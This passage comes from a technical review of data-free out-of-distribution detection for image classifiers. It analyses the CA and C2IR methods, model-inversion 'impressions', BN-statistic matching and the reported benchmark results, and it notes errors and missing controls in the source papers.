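The exponent $a$ controls how late the method starts to rely on the network's predictions. Suppose there are ten classes, $T = 1000$ and $a = 10$, and the network assigns "bird" a probability of 99% at both step 500 and step 1,000, with the other nine classes sharing the remaining 1%.

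At step 500, halfway along the chain, $\alpha = (1/2)^{10} = 1/1024$, or about 0.001, so the network's prediction has little effect on the target. The target for "bird" is $0.999 \times 10\% + 0.001 \times 99\% \approx 10.1\%$, and each other class gets just under 10%. At step 1,000, the end of the chain, $\alpha = 1$ and the target is the network's prediction, 99% for "bird" and 0.11% for each other class.

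The next table gives the target for "bird" at all six steps, again assuming that the network is 99% confident throughout.

| Exponent | t = 0 | t = 200 | t = 400 | t = 600 | t = 800 | t = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| a = 1 | 10.0% | 27.8% | 45.6% | 63.4% | 81.2% | 99.0% |
| a = 10 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 19.6% | 99.0% |
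| a = 100 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 99.0% |

At $a = 0$, the second network imitates the first. An earlier version of the paper used $a = 1$, which raises the target gradually. The 2025 revision uses $a = 10$, which comes close to labelling the first five images OOD and the last one ID.

The paper's Algorithm 1 swaps the two weights in the formula above, so implementations should use the formula. As written, Algorithm 1 would keep the network's prediction as the target for the starting noise and assign a uniform target to the finished impression, the reverse of the intended targets.

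### Distillation and the final score

The second network has one output per class, like the first. Write $q(x)$ for its probabilities. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the targets, summed over the synthetic images:

$$\min_{q} \sum_{x} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(x)\,\|\,Q(x)\big)$$

When an image's target is uniform over $K$ classes, this divergence equals $\log K$ minus the entropy of $q(x)$. Training on early images therefore spreads the detector's probabilities as evenly as possible.

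Distillation more often uses the divergence in the other direction, and the choice affects which mistakes are penalized more. In the ten-class example, a detector has a loss of 3.8 if it outputs a uniform distribution for the finished impression, and 2.2 if it assigns 99% to one class for the starting noise. The larger penalty for missing an ID example may partly offset the greater number of OOD examples.

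The anomaly score is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, one minus the maximum softmax probability, computed on a network trained to give low-confidence predictions on noise-like images. The frozen network labels the inputs that the detector accepts and gives no answer for the rest.

### What makes the last image an ID example

The assumption that late images are ID needs support, because earlier work by two of the same researchers treated similar images as OOD. *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* (Zhao, Cao and Lin, 2021) describes FIG, a method that searches for images the classifier is confident about. Its sampler, like CA's update, combines gradient steps with random noise. Zhao, Cao and Lin treat the resulting images as OOD examples that expose a weakness in the classifier, and fine-tune it to give them nearly uniform predictions. Unlike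 CA, FIG changes the classifier and needs the real training images.

High confidence is therefore not enough to make an image ID. In CA, the regulariser has to do that work, and an ablation on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 supports this. Zhao and colleagues compared four versions:

| Version | Regulariser | Needs training images? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepNone | None | No |
| DeepDream | Total variation and L2 norm | No |
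| DeepInversion (CA−) | Total variation, L2 norm and BN matching | No |
| DeepRecon (CA+) | Mean squared error against real images | Yes |

DeepNone detected OOD inputs less well than the frozen network's own confidence, which some of the other versions outperformed. Without a regulariser, the last images are probably still OOD despite their high confidence, so the detector learns to accept the wrong images.

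CA− is the data-free version, while CA+ pulls the chains towards real training images. If each CA+ chain has one photograph as its goal, and the label gradient is ignored, the squared error moves every pixel a fixed fraction of the remaining distance at each step, so the intermediate images show the photograph under fading noise. In CA−, object-like patterns have to emerge from the network's gradients, and the last image can contain features that no photograph has. Results for CA+ are therefore little evidence of how good the data-free images are.

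### Intermediate images as stand-ins for OOD data

Real OOD inputs are seldom noise, so it matters whether training on the intermediate images improves the detector more than training on noise would. In one relevant comparison, Zhao and colleagues tested DOE, DOS and GReg, which train with examples of OOD inputs, using the same OOD distribution that CA starts from. That distribution is apparently Gaussian noise. GReg, the best of the three, reached an average AUROC of 92.4% on CIFAR-10 and 82.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 93.6% and 83.5% for CA−. The methods also differ in other ways, so the gain from the intermediate images could be larger or smaller than these margins of 1.2 and 1.4 points.

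The images also cover only some kinds of OOD input. A chain passes from noise through faint and partial versions of its target class. Near-OOD inputs show clear pictures of objects outside the known classes, and no chain is directed toward those. Consistent with this, CA− with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet improved on the maximum softmax probability by 11.9 points for images of textures (far-OOD) but by only 1.8 points for SSB-hard (near-OOD).

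### Longer chains and larger exponents

Zhao and colleagues varied the chain length $T$ from 100 to 2,000 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Longer chains improved detection for both versions, and CA+ continued to outperform CA−. Because each chain supplies six evenly spaced images, a longer chain adds no training images and does not change the weights $\alpha$. The improvement must therefore come from the images, most likely because the later ones in a longer chain resemble the training data more closely.

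Detection was much better with any positive $a$ than with $a = 0$, so the amendment helps. The AUROC of CA+ peaked at around $a = 1$ and then declined slightly, while that of CA− rose steadily at first and fell as $a$ approached 1,000. The exact value of $a$ seems to matter little, which is useful because an operator without OOD examples can't tune it.

The paper attributes the decline to imbalance, since a large $a$ turns most of the images into OOD examples. Taking only six images per chain limits the imbalance, because the finished impression always has $\alpha = 1$ and makes up one in six training images. If the detector trained on all 1,001 images in each chain, only the last 67 would have a weight above one half at $a = 10$, and only the last one at $a = 1000$.

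### What the theorem covers

The paper also derives an upper limit on the detector's error rate. For chains with $T$ steps, the limit depends on $a$ only through the factor

$$\varphi(a) = \frac{(a+1)(2a+1)}{a^2}$$

which multiplies one of two terms. A smaller factor means a lower limit on the error. It is 6 at $a = 1$, 2.31 at $a = 10$ and 2.03 at $a = 100$, and it keeps falling towards 2. The theorem therefore always favours a larger $a$, although the experiments do not.

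The disagreement arises because the theorem uses a margin at each step that grows as the target's top probability falls. Flatter targets therefore give larger margins whether or not the images are OOD. A very large $a$ makes almost every target uniform, and this is an improvement by the theorem's measure even though it leaves the detector with hardly any ID examples to learn from.

The theorem assumes that the detector classifies every training image correctly, and it bounds the error only on new synthetic images drawn from the same mixture of noise, intermediate images and impressions. It doesn't cover real images, such as photographs from CIFAR-10 or house numbers from SVHN. Whether the detector works on those depends on how closely the synthetic images resemble real inputs, which the theorem doesn't address.

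Even for synthetic images, the guarantee is weak. The second term is $9/\sqrt{N\delta}$, where $N$ is the number of chains and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With 50,000 chains and $\delta = 0.05$, it equals 0.18, so the theorem can't guarantee an error rate below 18% for any value of $a$. The proof also assumes that all images are independent when it exchanges them between two samples, but images from the same chain are closely related.

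The swapped weights return in the proof. With the values printed there, the margin at step $t$ would be

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)\big(1+\alpha(t)\big)$$

Raising $a$ lowers $\alpha(t)$ at every step between the first and the last, so this margin would shrink and the limit would get worse. The published factor follows instead from $(1-1/K)(1-\alpha(t))$, which is the margin under the main formula if a constant in the proof is set to 1. The conclusion about $a$ can be derived, but not from the printed steps.

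### Detectors with a different architecture

The detector doesn't need to have the same architecture as the frozen network. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training seven kinds of detector on synthetic images from a ResNet-50 that had been trained on ImageNet. The detectors included two very small networks (LeNet and a multilayer perceptron) and one that adds adapter modules to an existing network. The AUROCs are averages over eight OOD sets. The last column shows how many real ImageNet images the CA− detector assigns to the correct class.

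| Detector | CA−: AUROC | CA+: AUROC | CA−: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.9% | 87.3% | 72.3% |
| SENet | 85.6% | 86.4% | 64.5% |
| ViT-L | 82.4% | 86.0% | 65.7% |
| Adapter (AIM) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 71.6% |
| VGG-16 | 68.4% | 84.6% | 56.3% |
| LeNet | 63.5% | 79.9% | 12.7% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 58.7% | 71.5% | 5.6% |

The ResNet-50's own maximum softmax probability, which needs no training, reaches 82.1% on the same sets. Four of the seven CA− detectors score lower, and ViT-L barely exceeds it.

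The two smallest networks can hardly classify ImageNet images, so their weak results are unsurprising. VGG-16 reaches 84.6% with images guided by real data, so its architecture can do the task, but it loses 16 points with the data-free images. The ResNet-50 loses less than half a point. The data-free images probably contain patterns that are much more useful to a ResNet-50 than to a VGG-16. Similarly, in the test by Yin and colleagues, a VGG-11 recognised fewer of a ResNet-50's DeepInversion images than any other network did. A detector with the frozen network's architecture may do well partly because it responds to the same patterns. The safest choice for an operator is to copy the architecture, which rules out a much smaller detector.

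The experiments also use ViT-L, a large vision transformer, as the frozen network, although it normally has no BN statistics to match. The paper describes the BN-matching term only as a penalty on the distribution of intermediate feature maps and does not explain what, if anything, replaced the BN statistics. CA− nevertheless averaged 87.4% on this network, about the same as on the ResNets. The researchers may have dropped the term, which would mean that BN matching matters less for CA than for distillation, or they may have computed the statistics from real images, in which case the result is not data-free.

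### A learned detector or explicit class statistics

At inference, C2IR needs access to every layer of the frozen network but no extra forward pass. CA needs a complete second network, which adds 25.6 million parameters if it is the size of a ResNet-50, and an accepted input passes through both networks. However, CA does not need access to the frozen network's internal layers after training, so the detector can run as a separate program in front of a classifier that returns only labels.

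A learned detector can also recognise the offsetting channel changes that C2IR's weighted mean misses, provided that the synthetic images contain them.

C2IR is easier to inspect than CA. Its score is a sum over layers, so an operator can see which layer caused an alarm, how far the weighted mean was from the reference, and which class the reference belongs to. CA returns only class probabilities. An operator can look at the images CA learned from and check whether its top class agrees with the frozen network's prediction, but neither check shows why a particular input got a high score.

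The detector's reliance on softmax is a further weakness. If the detector is built from ReLU units, the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to it as well as to the network it protects, regardless of what it learned from the chains. C2IR's deviations tend to grow as activations become more extreme, so C2IR is more likely than the detector to flag the extreme inputs that the theorem describes.

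## What the synthetic images capture and what they miss

C2IR and CA both use impressions in place of training images, C2IR to estimate class means and CA to supply ID examples. But inversion only lowers a loss, and images quite unlike the training data can also have a low loss. How much this matters depends on which image properties a detector uses.

### What the loss fixes and what it leaves free

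The frozen network contributes two requirements to the inversion loss. The network must assign each image its target label, and each batch must match the stored mean and variance of every channel. For a layer with 64 channels, the second requirement uses 64 means and 64 variances, however many classes there are. Neither requirement directly constrains how the channels vary together, whether a class contains several kinds of image, how often unusual examples occur, or details that don't affect the classifier's output.

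Two channels that both have mean 0 and variance 1 may rise and fall together, move in opposite directions or vary independently, and the stored values are the same in all three cases. The next layer supplies some of the missing information. If one of its channels adds the two, and we ignore the ReLU in between, the variance of the sum is $2 + 2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. A stored variance of 3 then implies a correlation of 0.5. Haroush and colleagues rely on the network's structure in this way to preserve relations between layers. But if both layers have 64 channels, the 64 variances in the second cannot determine the 2,016 correlations between channels in the first. These variances also describe all classes together rather than each class separately.

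Matching the stored values is therefore weak evidence that an image resembles the training data. Haroush and colleagues measured how far several datasets diverge from the BN statistics of a network trained on CIFAR-10. The divergence was 0.023 for the CIFAR-10 training images and 0.022 for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.182 for SVHN and 0.498 for random images. CIFAR-100 thus matches the stored statistics as well as the training images do, even though it contains classes that CIFAR-10 lacks, such as bottles and apples. BN matching can make impressions resemble photographs of objects in general, but only the label term ties them to particular classes.

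The two requirements also conflict. When Haroush and colleagues optimised images for the label and smoothness alone, the divergence fell at first and then grew as the network became more confident. On an ImageNet network, the divergence was 0.050 for real images, 0.052 for synthetic images made without labels and 0.059 for those made with labels.

### Pooled statistics and class statistics

The conflict is worst when all the images in a batch belong to one class. Suppose two classes are equally common, and one channel has a mean of −1 in the first and +1 in the second, with a variance of 1 in each. The pooled mean is 0, and the pooled variance is 2 because the distance between the class means adds 1 to the variance within the classes.

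A batch containing only the first class should have a mean of −1 and a variance of 1. DeepInversion's feature term penalizes these correct values by $|-1-0| + |1-2| = 2$, but it doesn't penalize a batch with mean 0 and variance 2, which has lost all information about its class.

The label term pulls the other way, and the result depends on the weight of the feature term. Assume that the network's probabilities follow the true odds between the two classes, that all images in the batch have the same activation $x$, and that only the mean has to match. The cross-entropy for the first class is then $\log(1+e^{2x})$, and the feature term is $\alpha_{\text{f}}|x|$. For weights up to 1, the two balance at

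$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\alpha_{\text{f}}}{2-\alpha_{\text{f}}}$$

| Weight of the feature term | Resulting mean (true value: −1) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.83 |
| 0.24 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.55 |
| 1 or more | 0 |

Only one weight gives the right answer, and an operator without data can't tell which. A smaller weight exaggerates the class, and a larger one erases it. The numbers in the table don't apply to a real network, where many channels share the pull at each layer. But the weights used in practice do vary widely. Yin and colleagues list values from 1 to 100 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet.

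Mixing the classes within a batch removes the conflict. If half the batch comes from each class and all images have realistic activations, the batch has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, so the feature term is zero. The operator can then sort the finished images by label and compute a mean for each class.

However, the correct solution is not the only one. Let the class means be $-m$ and $+m$, and the variance within each class $w$. The batch matches the stored values whenever

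$$m^2 + w = 2$$

The true values are $m = 1$ and $w = 1$, but $m = 1.41$ and $w = 0$, which shrinks each class to a single point, fit just as well. The label term is lower for the second solution because every image moves away from the boundary between the classes. The average cross-entropy falls from 0.36 to 0.06. Even mixed batches may therefore push the class means too far apart and make the images within a class too similar. This would fit the finding that a ResNet-18 classifies far more DeepInversion images correctly than real ones.

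The mix of classes in each batch should also resemble that of the training data. If an operator draws 100 labels at random in the two-class example, a split of 55 to 45 is normal. The correct batch mean is then ±0.1, but the feature term still pulls it to 0. Using equal numbers of each class avoids this if the training classes were equally common, but with many classes it requires a large batch. Haroush and colleagues draw random labels for every batch, and their batches for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet hold 80 images, so each batch lacks most of the 1,000 classes. Yin and colleagues use 1,216 images per batch for ImageNet.

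Chen and colleagues don't state how they composed their batches for C2IR. They describe a separate set of impressions for each class, but these could come from one-class batches or from mixed batches sorted afterwards. If one-class batches had matched the stored BN means exactly, every class would have the same mean and the impressions would be useless. Their comparison with real class means rules this out, at least for birds, the one class they show. Either the batches were mixed, or the label term kept one-class batches from fully matching the stored means. Mixing classes within each batch is the safer choice when reimplementing C2IR.

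### Too little variety

A BN layer computes its variance over every position in every image, so the stored value is the sum of three parts:

$$\text{stored variance} = \text{between classes} + \text{between images of a class} + \text{between positions in an image}$$

Inversion only has to match the total variance. If all impressions of a class have the same channel averages, larger differences between positions within each image can make up for the missing variance. So the BN statistics can't ensure that impressions vary as much as real images do, particularly in the channel averages that C2IR and many other detectors use.

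*Diversifying Sample Generation for Accurate Data-Free Quantization* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2021) compared 256 real images with 256 from ZeroQ, a quantisation method that matches BN statistics without using labels, and found such a loss of variety. In one channel of a ResNet-18, the mean and standard deviation of each image's activations clustered tightly around the stored values for the ZeroQ images but were widely scattered for the real ones. The combined activations of the ZeroQ images also almost exactly followed a normal curve with the stored mean and variance, while those of the real images were visibly offset from it.

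This evidence comes from a single channel. Labels would force at least some variety between classes but would add little within a class, since all images with the same label are optimized toward the same target.

To make the synthetic images more varied, Zhang, Qin and colleagues change the loss in two ways. First, the loss ignores differences from the stored mean or standard deviation that fall below a limit. To set this limit without training data, they feed 1,024 noise images through the network, measure how far the images' statistics lie from the stored ones, and take the 90th percentile of the gaps. Second, the loss counts a different layer twice for each image in a batch, so the images no longer share one objective.

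The synthetic images were used to quantise a ResNet-18 to 4 bits. This tests their variety, because the right range for the activations depends on how widely the activations spread. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for four ways of choosing the range. The original network reaches 71.5%.

| How the range is chosen | ZeroQ images | More varied images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest value | 26.0% | 34.5% | 31.9% |
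| Percentiles | 32.2% | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Moving average | 32.3% | 35.2% | 42.7% |
| Smallest squared error | 39.4% | 40.0% | 41.5% |

The more varied images give higher accuracy than the ZeroQ images in every row. Most of the gain in the first row comes from the tolerance, which alone raises accuracy from 26.0% to 33.4%. Real images do worse than the more varied images only in that row, probably because a few extreme activations can stretch a range based on the smallest and largest values. With the other three methods, real images are still 1.5 to 7.5 points better, so the changes recover only part of the missing variety.

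*Diverse Sample Generation* (2021), an extended version of this work, adds a third change, which discourages correlations between the images in a batch.

A tolerance would also help with one-class batches. In the two-class example, the correct batch differs from the pooled values by 1 in its mean and by 0.41 in its standard deviation, so limits of that size would remove its penalty. But a mean of 0 would have no penalty either, so the tolerance would only stop the BN term from pulling the batch away from its class mean, and wouldn't help locate that mean.

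Yin and colleagues describe a visible form of the same problem. Their DeepInversion images tend to have similar colours and simple backgrounds, such as plain green for grass or blue for the sea. They suggest that a trained classifier may keep only the information it needs to recognise the object, in which case the background details cannot be recovered from it. They also suggest that the images may look alike because they all start from the same kind of Gaussian noise. The style of the images changes with the optimisation settings too, so some of the similarity comes from the method and not from the training data.

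An experiment on pruning gives an idea of how much is missing. Yin and colleagues removed half the filters of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then retrained the network to imitate the original, using images from different sources:

| Images used for retraining | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 100,000 ImageNet images | 69.8% |
| 127,000 images from MS COCO | 66.0% |
| 165,000 DeepInversion images | 55.9% |
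| The same, plus images from Adaptive DeepInversion | 60.7% |

Retraining the pruned network without labels on photographs from MS COCO, a different collection of everyday images, worked better than retraining it on a larger number of synthetic images made to imitate the training data. Adding images on which the original and pruned networks disagreed closed about a third of the gap to real ImageNet images, which suggests that lack of variety was a large part of the problem.

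### How far synthetic features lie from real ones

Synthetic images can get the centre of a class wrong, as well as its spread. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Always Be Dreaming* for continual learning, in which a network learns new classes in stages without keeping the old images. Synthetic images of the old classes can help the network retain what it learned before. Yin and colleagues had found that this works well when the new classes are very different from the old ones. After they added 200 bird species from another dataset to an ImageNet network, its accuracy on ImageNet was 65.5% with synthetic images of the old classes and 68.1% with real ones. Smith, Hsu and colleagues found that when the old and new classes came from the same dataset, the synthetic images worked no better than an older method that uses none.

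To find out why, Smith and colleagues divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into groups of ten. A ResNet learned the first group from real images, then the second group from real images mixed with synthetic images of the first. They then compared the network's last feature vectors, using the distance

$$\mathrm{MID}(a,b) = \left\lVert \frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sigma_a} \right\rVert_2$$

where $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the mean features of two sets of images and $\sigma_a$ contains the standard deviation of each feature in the first set. If two features differ by 3 and 4 standard deviations and the rest agree, the distance is 5.

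Real images of the first group lay much farther from synthetic images of the same classes than from real images of the second group. The network's features depended more on whether an image was synthetic than on what it showed. A second measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions and not just their means, gave the same order. As a result, after all ten groups, the network classified only 10.9% of test images correctly, compared with 69.9% for a network trained on all the classes at once.

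However, this network was not frozen. During the second stage, all images of old classes were synthetic and all images of new classes were real, so the network could lower its loss by learning to tell synthetic from real. Smith and colleagues removed this way of lowering the loss by computing the classification loss over the new classes only, and they made other changes as well. With the same synthetic images, the distance between real and synthetic images became much smaller, and the final accuracy rose to 33.7%. The large gap therefore came partly from further training. The experiment still shows that the synthetic images differ consistently from real ones in a way that a network can learn to detect.

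Tong and colleagues provide evidence closer to the frozen case. They also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100 in ten stages, and after each stage they plotted the features of real and synthetic images of the classes it had just learned. The synthetic images came from an earlier method that relies on a label loss. Real and synthetic images formed different clusters in the plots, which cover the first six stages. At the first stage the network had seen only real images, so it had not been trained to tell the two kinds apart. The plots use t-SNE, which distorts distances when it reduces the features to two dimensions, so they can show that the features differ but not by how much.

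Tong and colleagues blame the label loss, which many different features can satisfy. Suppose a network has two features, and each is the logit of one class. The feature vectors (4, 1) and (7, 4) both put the first class's logit 3 above the second's, which gives the first class a probability of 95.3%. The label loss is therefore the same for both vectors, although they are more than 4 units apart.

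Their correction gives inversion a complete feature vector as its target instead of a label:

1. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the real features of each class, and draw possible targets from it.
2. Select a varied set of targets, using a small network trained on the real features.
3. Start at the last block of layers. Optimise its input until its output matches the target, while keeping the mean and standard deviation of the input near their stored values.
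4. Use the result as the target for the block before, and continue back to the image.
5. Optimise the image briefly through the whole network, to correct errors that have built up between blocks.

In one test, CLIP, a large model trained on pairs of images and texts, learned CIFAR-100 in ten stages. Its final accuracy was 79.4% without synthetic images and 77.8% with images made from labels. Using targets from the Gaussian distributions gave 80.4%, and selecting varied targets raised this to 81.1%. On a smaller ResNet, the full correction improved accuracy from 41.9% to 43.9% with the same training losses.

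An operator with only a frozen network can't use this correction directly, because the Gaussian distributions come from real features. The weights of the final layer may be a partial substitute. In a network that shows neural collapse, each class's weight vector points roughly towards the class's mean feature, measured from the overall mean. The length and spread of the features would still be unknown.

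### Which statistics survive inversion

The mean of a class can be accurate even when the impressions vary much less than real images. If the real images are scattered evenly around some point and the impressions all lie close to it, the mean of the impressions is still correct. C2IR also averages 2,500 impressions per class, which reduces the random error in each channel's mean to a fiftieth of the standard deviation among the impressions. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the impressions share, such as when inversion always exaggerates the features of a class.

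In the two-class example, inversion may place the class means at −1.41 and +1.41 instead of −1 and +1. A typical image of the second class, with an activation of 1, then deviates by 0.41 instead of 0. An OOD image with an activation of 0 deviates by 1.41 instead of 1, so it still has the higher score. The ranking can therefore stay mostly the same even when the class means are exaggerated.

C2IR is more vulnerable to a small error in the same direction in many channels. In the earlier example of 512 independent channels, the weighted mean has a standard deviation of about 0.018 between ID images. If the impressions of a class have activations that are 0.05 too low in every channel, the reference is off by almost three standard deviations. Ordinary ID images then get high scores, and an OOD image with slightly low activations looks normal. Matching BN statistics in mixed batches gives some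 protection, because the average over all classes must stay near the stored mean, so an error in one class must be offset by opposite errors in others.

The estimated mean can also shift when the synthetic images leave out some kinds of training image. Suppose half the trucks in the training data are fire engines, with an activation of 10 in some channel, and half are white vans, with an activation of 0. The true mean is 5. If inversion produces only vans, the estimate is 0, which is far from the activation of every fire engine.

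Covariances depend directly on spread, so they are less reliable than means. If the impressions have a quarter of the true variance in every direction, all squared Mahalanobis distances from the class means are four times too large, but the ranking and the AUROC don't change. But the loss of variance is probably uneven, which can place an ID image farther from the class mean than an OOD image. Suppose two uncorrelated channels each have a true variance of 1, but their variances in the impressions are 1 and 0.01. An ordinary ID image that deviates by 1 in the second channel gets a squared distance of $1/0.01 = 100$, while an OOD image that deviates by 5 in the first channel gets only 25.

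Haroush and colleagues doubt that a network's weights can capture the full variance of its training data. If they are right, better optimisation can't recover all of that variance.

Impressions capture extreme values even less accurately, because these come from unusual images. The Gram-matrix detector uses extreme values to set its ranges. If an entry runs from 2 to 10 in real images but only from 5 to 7 in impressions, a real image with a value of 9 adds $(9-7)/7 = 0.29$ to its score when it should add nothing. The detector also depends on correlations between channels, which inversion leaves mostly unconstrained. Both weaknesses may contribute to the detector's poor results on impressions, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a shift in the image distribution.

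Nearest-neighbour detectors score an input by its distance to the closest stored examples, so those examples need to cover the whole class. If only vans are stored, a fire engine at distance 10 from its nearest neighbour scores as more anomalous than an OOD image at distance 4. CA's impressions need similar coverage because its second network learns from them which images to accept. If the impressions show only typical members of a class, the network may reject unusual ones.

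A detector also needs a threshold, and one set on impressions will be too tight because impressions vary less than real images. Suppose the deviations of real images follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and those of impressions have a standard deviation of 0.5. A limit of 0.98 accepts 95% of the impressions but only 67% of the real images. A detector can therefore have a good AUROC and still raise too many false alarms.

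### Do the images need to look natural?

C2IR's impressions don't need to look natural, because the detector stores average activations and never compares images directly. An impression that looks like noise to a person would work if it produced the same channel averages as real images of its class. Accordingly, the inversion loss that Chen and colleagues give for C2IR has only the label and BN terms and omits those that make images smooth.

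Results are mixed on whether a smoothness term helps. Tong and colleagues found that removing it made no difference to accuracy on ResNets. Zhang, Qin and colleagues found a benefit when they quantised the weights of a ResNet-18 to 3 bits. Accuracy was 56.1% with their more varied images, 58.3% after they added labels to the loss and 61.3% after they also added an image prior, compared with 64.2% for real images. Haroush and colleagues observed that matching the BN statistics alone already makes images somewhat smoother, so an explicit smoothness term may add little in some networks.

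The appearance of a synthetic image can still indicate errors in its activations. C2IR averages each channel over the whole image, so if a bird fills a quarter of the picture, three quarters of the average comes from the background. Suppose a channel that responds to leaves has an activation of 4 on the bird and 8 on a real background of foliage. Its average is 7, but it falls to 2.5 if the impression shows plain green instead, with an activation of 2. The BN term would penalize such a drop if it affected every class, but images of other classes in the batch can offset a drop in a single class.

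Unnatural images are a greater risk for CA because a second network learns from them. That network trains on no real photographs and may learn to treat patterns produced by inversion as a sign that an image is ID. Real images lack those patterns, so the detector could reject them. Smith and colleagues' network learned a similar distinction when that lowered its loss. This problem could help explain the VGG-16 detector's poor results with data-free images.

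## How close the synthetic statistics come to real data

Chen and colleagues tested C2IR on only one network, the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. Each test mixed 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 OOD images. The seven OOD sets were SVHN, CIFAR-100, iSUN, and resized and cropped versions of both Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. Resizing shrinks the whole image to 32 by 32 pixels, while cropping cuts out a piece of that size. All figures in the table are percentages.

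| OOD set | Softmax: AUROC | Energy: AUROC | C2IR: AUROC | Energy: TNR at 95% TPR | C2IR: TNR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 94.9 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 76.2 | 89.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 95.6 | 96.9 | 98.5 | 81.1 | 92.4 |
| iSUN | 95.0 | 96.5 | 97.9 | 76.9 | 89.2 |
| LSUN, resized | 95.2 | 96.6 | 99.1 | 80.1 | 92.2 |
| LSUN, cropped | 93.5 | 94.8 | 98.3 | 56.6 | 86.9 |
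| SVHN | 94.3 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 77.6 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 91.1 | 50.1 | 58.9 |
| Average | 93.7 | 94.8 | 97.5 | 71.2 | 86.2 |

C2IR performs best on every set. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the energy score wrongly accepts 29% of OOD images on average, compared with 14% for C2IR. The gain is smallest on CIFAR-100, where C2IR accepts 41% of the OOD images.

CIFAR-100 is also the best test of whether a detector recognises unfamiliar content. According to Zhang and colleagues, both CIFAR sets come from a larger collection, Tiny Images, so they barely differ in appearance. Tiny ImageNet also shows objects, but C2IR's AUROC is more than seven points higher on it than on CIFAR-100. Much of what C2IR detects in the other sets may therefore be a difference in how the pictures look rather than what they show.

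Chen and colleagues also compared C2IR with ODIN, tuned on the training images. ODIN's AUROC on SVHN was 87.0%, below the plain softmax score. Sastry and Oore report 96.7% for ODIN on another ResNet-34, with settings tuned on SVHN samples. The energy score is the fairer baseline because it needed no tuning.

C2IR's lead over scores that don't need inversion is less certain. C2IR improved on the energy score by 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.2 on SVHN, while ClaFR improved on it by about one point on each. *GAIA* improved on the energy score by 7.1 points, averaged over five OOD sets. The networks and some of the OOD sets differ, so these figures don't show which method is best.

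### The same impressions in other detectors

Chen and colleagues used the impressions in place of real training images in three detectors. One was Sastry and Oore's Gram-matrix detector. The other two train a new network. Generalized ODIN gives this network a final layer that splits its confidence into two parts, and the one-dimensional-subspace method trains it to place the features of each class along a single line. The table shows AUROCs for CIFAR-10 networks. The second row comes from Sastry and Oore, and the others come from Chen and colleagues.

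| Detector | Images used | Tiny ImageNet, resized | LSUN, resized | SVHN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Real ID and OOD | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| Gram | Real ID | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| C2IR | Impressions | 98.7 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| Gram | Impressions | 84.7 | 82.5 | 94.2 | 87.1 |
| Generalized ODIN | Impressions | 53.9 | 62.8 | 79.4 | 65.4 |
| One-dimensional subspaces | Impressions | 37.8 | 36.2 | 64.2 | 46.1 |

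C2IR's AUROC is within about half a point of the Mahalanobis detector's, but both are so close to 100% that C2IR still ranks twice as many pairs of ID and OOD images wrongly (1.1% of them). The TNR shows the gap more clearly. Sastry and Oore list a Mahalanobis TNR of 97.1% on resized Tiny ImageNet and 98.8% on resized LSUN, while C2IR's figures are 89.0% and 92.2%. C2IR therefore misses about four times as many OOD images on Tiny ImageNet and about six times as many on LSUN.

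On SVHN, C2IR's TNR of 94.5% would beat the 87.8% listed for the Mahalanobis detector. But the 87.8% may be wrong, because Lee and colleagues reported 91.5% for the same task even without the final input adjustment meant to improve the result.

The rows also describe different networks. The Mahalanobis figures match those in Sastry and Oore's paper to the decimal, so Chen and colleagues probably took them from earlier work. Sastry and Oore used a ResNet-34 released by Lee and colleagues. On that network, the softmax score reaches 91.0%, 91.0% and 89.9% on the three OOD sets, about four points lower than on Chen and colleagues' network, so C2IR started from a higher baseline.

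With that caveat, the Gram detector loses 12.6 points on average when impressions replace real images. It loses 15 and 17 points on the resized sets and 5 on SVHN. The resized sets go from being the easiest of the three with real images to the hardest with impressions, and the same is true for the two detectors that train a network on impressions. Images made by inversion may contain fine patterns that resemble traces of resizing, which would make the resized photographs look more like in-distribution images. That could also explain why the one-dimensional-subspace method scores below chance on the resized sets.

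Generalized ODIN probably loses even more. *Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty* reports that a ResNet-18 trained with this method on real CIFAR-10 images reached 90.1% on Tiny ImageNet, 93.7% on LSUN and 97.8% on SVHN. The figures with impressions are 18 to 36 points lower, although the networks differ and the versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN may too. Like CA's detector, a network trained only on impressions may handle real photographs badly. C2IR and the Gram detector avoid this problem because they keep the original network.

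These results show that impressions are a poor general replacement for training images. C2IR also uses a different score, so the results don't establish that its class means are accurate.

### The missing control

The most direct test would be to compute C2IR's score twice on the same network, once with class means from impressions and once with class means from real images. Chen and colleagues do not report this test, although they had the training images and would only have needed to pass them through the network.

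Comparing the impressions with the stored BN means shows only that the impressions are better than the statistics already in the file. Comparing them with real class means would show how much they could still improve.

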